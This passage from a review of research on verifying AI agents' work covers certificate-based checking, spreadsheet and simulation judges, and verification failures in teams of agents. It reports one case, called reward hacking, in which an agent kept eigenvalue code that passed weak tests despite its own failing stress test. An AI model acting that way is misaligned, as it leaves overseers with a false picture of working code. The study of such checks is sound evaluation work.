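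2. A compiler writes the requirements for the finished task. It sees only the task and basic information about the environment before the run. The agent therefore can't narrow the goal to, say, passing the tests it was given.
3. A critic attacks the requirements. It tries to describe a wrong result that would meet all of them, or a correct result that would break one. The compiler then revises the list, and the exchange can last up to four rounds.
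4. For each requirement, an "oracle" proposes a way to check it, an executor runs the check and a reviewer decides whether the evidence is good enough.

An ordinary program then works out the verdict by fixed rules, so no model can simply declare that a run passed.

| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement held on decisive evidence, at least some of it from the environment |
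| Supported | Every requirement held, but some of the evidence rests on stated assumptions |
| Partial | Every check that could run succeeded, but at least one could not run |
| Unverified | A check broke down or failed its review, or all the evidence came from the record |
| Refuted | Decisive evidence showed that the result breaks a mandatory requirement |

A crashed check never counts in the agent's favour. The system ignores mistakes in the agent's reasoning if the result meets the requirements. It saves the verdict and its evidence as a "certificate", which a person can inspect and rerun.

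### Choosing among finished runs

Sun and colleagues tested the system on five recorded runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They rebuilt each run's final state by replaying its commands in the official environment. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and failed on three, so the choice of run mattered only on the other 36.

Agent-as-a-Verifier earned credit on 30 of those 36 tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores only the record, got 24 with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. LLM-as-a-Verifier was at a disadvantage because it normally averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Luna's probabilities are not available, so the method had to use a single written score instead. Of its 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, which left little to separate good runs from bad ones. With its best published settings and a different model, LLM-as-a-Verifier got about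 28 of the 36, about two fewer than Agent-as-a-Verifier.

The scoring rule also favours the new system. A task earned credit if any top-ranked run had passed, even if it tied with a failed run, but a real system has to submit one run. Ties are more likely with five verdicts than with a fine-grained score. If 12 of the 30 credits came from ties between one passing and one failing run, choosing at random would solve 24 tasks on average, no more than the rival. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the system separates runs with the same verdict. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish how often the system would submit a working solution.

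The six tasks it missed show three limits of inspecting the environment:

- **The agent's own work became the standard.** On two tasks, the system verified a failed run by checking it against something the agent had produced. In one case this was a database that the agent itself had repaired.
- **It read a requirement too literally.** On two tasks, it refuted the only run that had passed. One program imported Python's standard `sys` module, although the task had named only three other modules.
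- **It could not run the decisive check.** On the other two, all the runs ended up unverified. One check needed an image-segmentation model that could not run in the isolated test environment.

The most serious problem with this approach is that the validator may use the agent's own work as the standard. Files in the environment are not independent evidence if the agent made them, and comparing one of its outputs with another can confirm a shared mistake. Sun and colleagues reran some of the failed judgments with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra. It corrected both of Luna's errors on a document-ranking task, where Luna had accepted a wrong result because it relied on the agent's own ranking. But Terra repeated Luna's errors of accepting the repaired database and rejecting the program that imported `sys`.

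### A bug that the benchmark missed

In one case, the system found a fault in a run that had passed the benchmark's tests. The task was to compute the largest-magnitude eigenvalue λ of a matrix A, and its eigenvector v, faster than the NumPy library does. The answer had to satisfy Av = λv to within a small tolerance.

For a 2×2 matrix with top row (a, b), the agent's program used the eigenvector (b, λ − a), which is algebraically correct but can fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. The system tried 4,083 matrices and found one where both top-row entries were about −5.4 × 10²³ and the bottom row was about (−0.53, 0.93). Here λ and a differ by less than 1, but the computer's number format can only represent values about 67 million apart at that size. The program therefore calculated λ − a as exactly zero and returned the vector (−1, 0). The second entry of Av was then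 0.53 while that of λv was 0, so the vector was not an eigenvector. NumPy handled the same matrix correctly.

The benchmark tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size. Its speed test used 100 more per size but never checked the answers. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, meaning that it exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. That is a strong term for a rounding error on an extreme input, but the agent kept the faulty code after its own stress test reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix. The case also shows a problem with measuring validators against benchmark results. The benchmark scored this run as correct, so a validator that rejects it would be counted as wrong.

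### Checking while the agent works

The same system can check claims that an agent submits during a run. It checks them in the background and returns any counterexample with its next reply. On two of the three benchmarks below, an agent that tried to finish without a certificate had to continue, up to three times for each final claim. Luna served as both agent and validator.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with Agent-as-a-Verifier |
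|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, selected tasks | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent reached the same wrong answer with and without the system. The answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The system refuted it with a mathematical argument, and the agent then found the right value.

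Each version of the agent attempted each task only once, so some of the differences are luck. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the system and 6 only without it. If the system made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The split was 11 to 3 on CyberGym and 3 to 0 on FrontierMath. Over all three benchmarks it was 30 to 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,000 experiments. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

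It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from inspecting the environment. Runs with the system took about ten times as long, and the agent working alone did not get a matching amount of computation. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, some of the gain may have come just from sending the agent back to work. Stechly and colleagues had found in their puzzles that repeated attempts with a sound checker often helped as much as detailed feedback. In CyberGym, the agent must produce an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version. This is a somewhat cleaner test because the agent had two hours per task with or without the validator, and nothing forced it to continue. The validator's own model calls were still extra computation.

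A fairer comparison would let the unaided agent use the additional time for more attempts and give it a quick way to choose among them. Certifying one finished run took tens of minutes, while producing one took about three minutes. In the selection test, at least one of five runs succeeded on 86 of the 89 tasks, so repeated attempts could be a strong alternative.

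## What the validation step itself adds, measured in 2025 and 2026

Some of the improvement with Agent-as-a-Verifier may have come from the extra time its runs took. Many reports of a validator's success have a similar problem, because developers often add better prompts, more tools or extra attempts along with the validator. Comparing the resulting pipeline with the bare model then measures the combined effect of all these changes, not the effect of the validator alone.

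A fair test compares the pipeline with and without the validator, keeping the generator, prompt, tools and total computation the same. It also counts rescues (wrong answers the validator fixes) separately from regressions (correct answers it breaks). A validator that gains two tasks in 100 through two rescues and no regressions is a safe addition, but one that gains the same two through 12 rescues and 10 regressions could do harm once a better generator leaves it fewer errors to fix. Published tests rarely meet all these conditions.

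### A business agent and its spreadsheet verifier

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) breaks down the results of Leni, a commercial AI agent for business analysis, on 400 tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified. A task counts as solved only if every cell in the answer region is right.

Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook with a Python library that writes formulas without calculating them, so Opus can't read their results. LibreOffice, a spreadsheet program, then recalculates the file, and a small model with about 4 billion parameters compares the values with the task. If the small model flags a discrepancy, Opus makes a fix and the small model checks again. This loop runs at most twice.

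| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt | 80.25% |
| With Leni's prompt and scaffolding, including a self-check | 89.75% |
| With the separate verifier as well | 91.25% |

The verifier contributed only 1.5 points of the full system's 11-point gain. The other 9.5 points are approximate because the first row comes from a public leaderboard, not Dastidar's own test. The second version already included a self-check, so the 1.5 points measure what a separate verifier adds to self-checking, which may be less than checking adds overall.

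The verifier's verdicts on 397 workbooks explain the small gain.

| | Workbook right | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier flagged it | 0 | 8 |

It caught 8 of 40 errors, or 20%, and Opus repaired six of those eight, or 75%. With about 10% of the workbooks wrong to begin with, the gain is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.015,

or 1.5 points. There were no regressions because the verifier never flagged a correct workbook. By the break-even rule, a validator without false alarms can't lower accuracy, however few errors it catches.

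Total scores from two full runs of Leni can differ by about 3 points, so comparing them could not have detected an effect this small, but counting rescues within one run can. If the verifier's changes were as likely to do harm as good, a split as uneven as six to none would occur only about 3% of the time. The catch rate is less certain, since 8 catches out of 40 errors is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 35%. Improving the catch rate also offers the largest gain, because 32 of the 35 tasks that Leni finally failed had passed the verifier. Catching all 40 errors and repairing 75% of them would have added 7.5 points.

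In another test, Opus replaced the small model in comparing the recalculated values with the task, and rescues fell from six to two. Dastidar takes this as evidence that a verifier should be independent of the generator. That fits the research on self-preference, but the comparison rests on single internal runs, and the small model also had special training in checking spreadsheets. The study did not test a model from another company without that training, which would have helped separate the effect of independence from that of training.

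Dastidar also expected checks to matter more in long tasks, where each step builds on the last. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. Checking every step with the verifier's catch and repair rates would raise this to about 65%. On GAIA, a set of questions that require many tool calls, checking seems to have added only about one point. Planning raised the score from roughly 60% to 70%, sending each step to a suitable model raised it to 74%, and the full system reached 75.2%. The 60%, 70% and 74% figures are rough internal estimates, so Dastidar's expectation about long tasks remains untested.

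The company estimates that a call to the small verifier costs about a tenth as much as the same call to a leading model. The study did not measure the delay or compare the verifier with repeated attempts at equal cost, and nobody has replicated the results. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni Inc. A vendor has more reason to exaggerate its product's total gain than to play down its verifier, so the 1.5 points for the verifier are probably more trustworthy than the 11 for the whole product.

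### Numerical checks on scientific simulations

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports a much larger effect. One agent turns a scientist's request into a formal specification, and another writes and runs the simulation. A "Judge Agent" checks the specification before the run and the result afterwards. On 72 problems that twelve scientists submitted from their own research, the system solved 89% with the Judge and 53% without it.

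Before a simulation runs, the specification has to pass five gates:

1. The units in the equations agree.
2. The starting values and the conditions at the edges of the simulated region are compatible with the problem.
3. The problem has a single, stable solution, and the chosen numerical method will converge on it.
4. The specification classifies the problem correctly.
5. The required accuracy is affordable with the available computing power.

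If a gate fails, the system redesigns the simulation, up to three times, or rejects the problem. After the run, the Judge checks the results for violations of physical laws, such as mass appearing from nowhere.

The third gate mattered most, and removing it alone caused 14 of the 72 tasks to fail. A simulation with too large a time step can finish normally and produce a smooth temperature map that is badly wrong. Other mistakes are easier to see. In one test on medical scans, the version without the Judge reconstructed the image as if the scanner had turned through 360 degrees instead of 180, and the edges were doubled.

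Yang also counted silent failures, meaning wrong results delivered without a warning, in a larger set of 134 cases. The rate fell from 42% without the Judge to 6% with the gates alone and 1.5% with the final audit. Part of the drop comes from refusals, since a rejected problem can't produce a silent failure. The two remaining failures occurred where a system can go more than one way, such as a column about to buckle. The simulation followed the wrong branch, and the checks could not detect the error.

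The 72-task result is the better measure of what the Judge adds, because it counts only solved problems. The system failed on 34 tasks without the Judge and eight with it, so the Judge removed about three quarters of the failures, compared with 15% for Leni's verifier. The Judge also had far more failures to correct, because the unchecked system was wrong on nearly half the tasks. The biggest difference was on research-level problems, where the success rate rose from 29% to 79%.

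The kind of check probably matters too. Numerical analysts have known for decades which properties a sound simulation must have, and a program can test for them directly. Leni's verifier instead had to check whether a column of numbers matched a request made in ordinary language. Yang's gates have a similar weakness at the start of the process, because a language model writes the specification. For 20 deliberately ambiguous requests, the model wrote wrong equations four times. The Judge caught all four, but a consistent specification of the wrong problem could still pass.

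Removing the Judge also removed the redesign rounds, so part of the 36-point difference may come from extra attempts. The checks took an average of 12% of the running time. Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the system. An independent coordinator collected the problems before the system ran on any of them, and the scientists judged the results against their own solutions. This reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

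### A judge in a document pipeline

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system, kept up to date with data from the system's sensors. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) presents a pipeline that reads a document about a digital twin, extracts 21 characteristics and turns them into a formal description. An LLM judge can grade each extracted characteristic from 1 to 5 and send back any that score below 4.

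The researchers tested the pipeline with six generators on five papers, 25 times each. The judge raised accuracy from about 85.4% to 87.3%, a relative gain of 2.11%, but lengthened the average run from 318 seconds to 905. They advise against using the judge where speed matters.

The accuracy measure may understate the judge's value because it records only whether the pipeline correctly reports a characteristic as present or absent, while the judge also graded how specific and well supported each description was. However, better extraction did not consistently help the next stage, in which the generator writes the formal description.

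A separate check at that stage worked much better. A reasoner, an ordinary program that tests syntax and logical consistency, inserts its error messages beside the faulty lines, and the generator tries again up to four times. For a 20-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of valid descriptions by an average of 39.6 points. The smallest model gained only 4.4 points, apparently because it could not use the messages. The largest, which started with a higher success rate, gained 19.0. The same program also determined which descriptions counted as valid, so the gains are in syntax and logical consistency, and a valid description can still be false.

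The table compares the three validators whose effect the studies measured against correct answers. The fourth column gives the net share of errors each one removed.

| Validator | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Errors removed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leni's spreadsheet verifier | 89.75% | 91.25% | 15% | Each check costs a tenth of a leading model's price |
| Yang's Judge Agent | 53% | 89% | 76% | 12% of running time |
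| DTScribe's LLM judge | 85.4% | 87.3% | 13% | Running time nearly tripled |

### Overriding a majority vote

Ma and Zhang found that a perfect selector could improve on majority voting by only about nine points. They also tested ways to correct the vote with new answers. They took a vote among 16 samples, then collected eight more answers to the same problem. They replaced the voted answer only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different one.

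The eight answers came from one of three sources: the same model reasoning through the problem again, programs that the same model wrote and a computer ran, or a second model solving the problem. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, and separates second models that were more accurate than the first from those that were less accurate.

| Source of the eight answers | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
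|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning, same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed programs, same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning changed only about 1% of the votes at k = 5, with hardly any regressions. In 31% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new samples repeated the mistake.

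With programs, k = 5 gave 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring one more program to agree removed all the observed regressions and left 2.6 rescues. The row for more reasoning also used eight additional responses, so it is a rough control for the extra computation. The comparison suggests that the programs helped by providing a different kind of evidence. In a smaller test, Ma and Zhang asked a model to predict what its programs would print instead of running them. The predictions never changed a vote. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but that gain came from only five questions.

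At a threshold of k = 5, a more accurate second model produced nine rescues and about half a regression per 100 cases. A less accurate one caused more regressions than rescues at k = 5 and k = 6, and its small gains at higher thresholds could be due to chance.

The gains from correcting with a stronger model look less useful when compared with using that model alone. Correcting the weakest model with the strongest gave 83.6% accuracy, using 24 responses per problem. A vote among eight responses from the strongest model gave 84.0%, so the weaker model's 16 responses added computation but no accuracy. Executed programs are the more interesting option for a developer who already uses the best model available.

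### Missing and faulty checks among several agents

In a system with several agents, one agent's unchecked mistake becomes another's starting point. Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of such systems into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they examined over 200 runs from seven systems and classified 21.3% of failures as verification failures. *Maat* (2026) points out that the percentages vary between revisions of the study. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives 23.5%, including 8.2% for missing or incomplete checks and 9.1% for checks that approved wrong work.

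These shares do not show how many failures a better validator would prevent. Leni's verifier approved 32 of the 35 workbooks that failed in the end, so those 32 would count as verification failures, but the generator made the mistakes and might not have been able to fix them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* calls incorrect verification strongly predictive of failure because, with Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since an agent that checks and approves a wrong final answer has also made a verification error.

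*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. In the independent design, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. The table shows how each design changed performance relative to a single agent.

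| Benchmark | Independent agents | Centralized agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% |
| Terminal-Bench | +2% | −19% |

The centralized design did better on four of the five, which is some evidence for checking results before combining them. But the orchestrator also planned the work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. In financial analysis, most of the improvement appeared even without an orchestrator. The contrary result, on Terminal-Bench, comes from only 20 tasks per combination.

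The study's best-known figures are that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized agents 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text of the runs. They don't measure how much more often teams fail. When Kim, Gu and colleagues divided the teams' task failure rate by the single agent's, they got only about 1.1 to 1.3. At a ratio of 1.3, if a single agent fails on 40% of tasks, a team fails on 52%.

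Coordination also added overhead, which the researchers put at 58% for independent agents and 285% for centralized ones, relative to a single agent. On a fixed budget, this leaves less computation for the task. To craft one item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. The centralized team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although neither job was necessary. Adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

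Too little checking, or the wrong kind, can hurt a team of agents, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes both problems in a forecasting experiment. In one case, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised one another's forecasts until the minority that had been right gave in.

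A validator can also fail for reasons unrelated to its judgment. *Viva La Vida* (2026) traces a fault in a team of agents searching for mathematical proofs to two rules that each seem cautious. A check that broke down counted as a rejection, and a proof needed every checker's approval. If each of three checkers breaks down 10% of the time, independently of the others, these rules reject 27% of correct proofs through breakdowns alone. The verifier's output also contaminated the memory that the agents relied on in later attempts.
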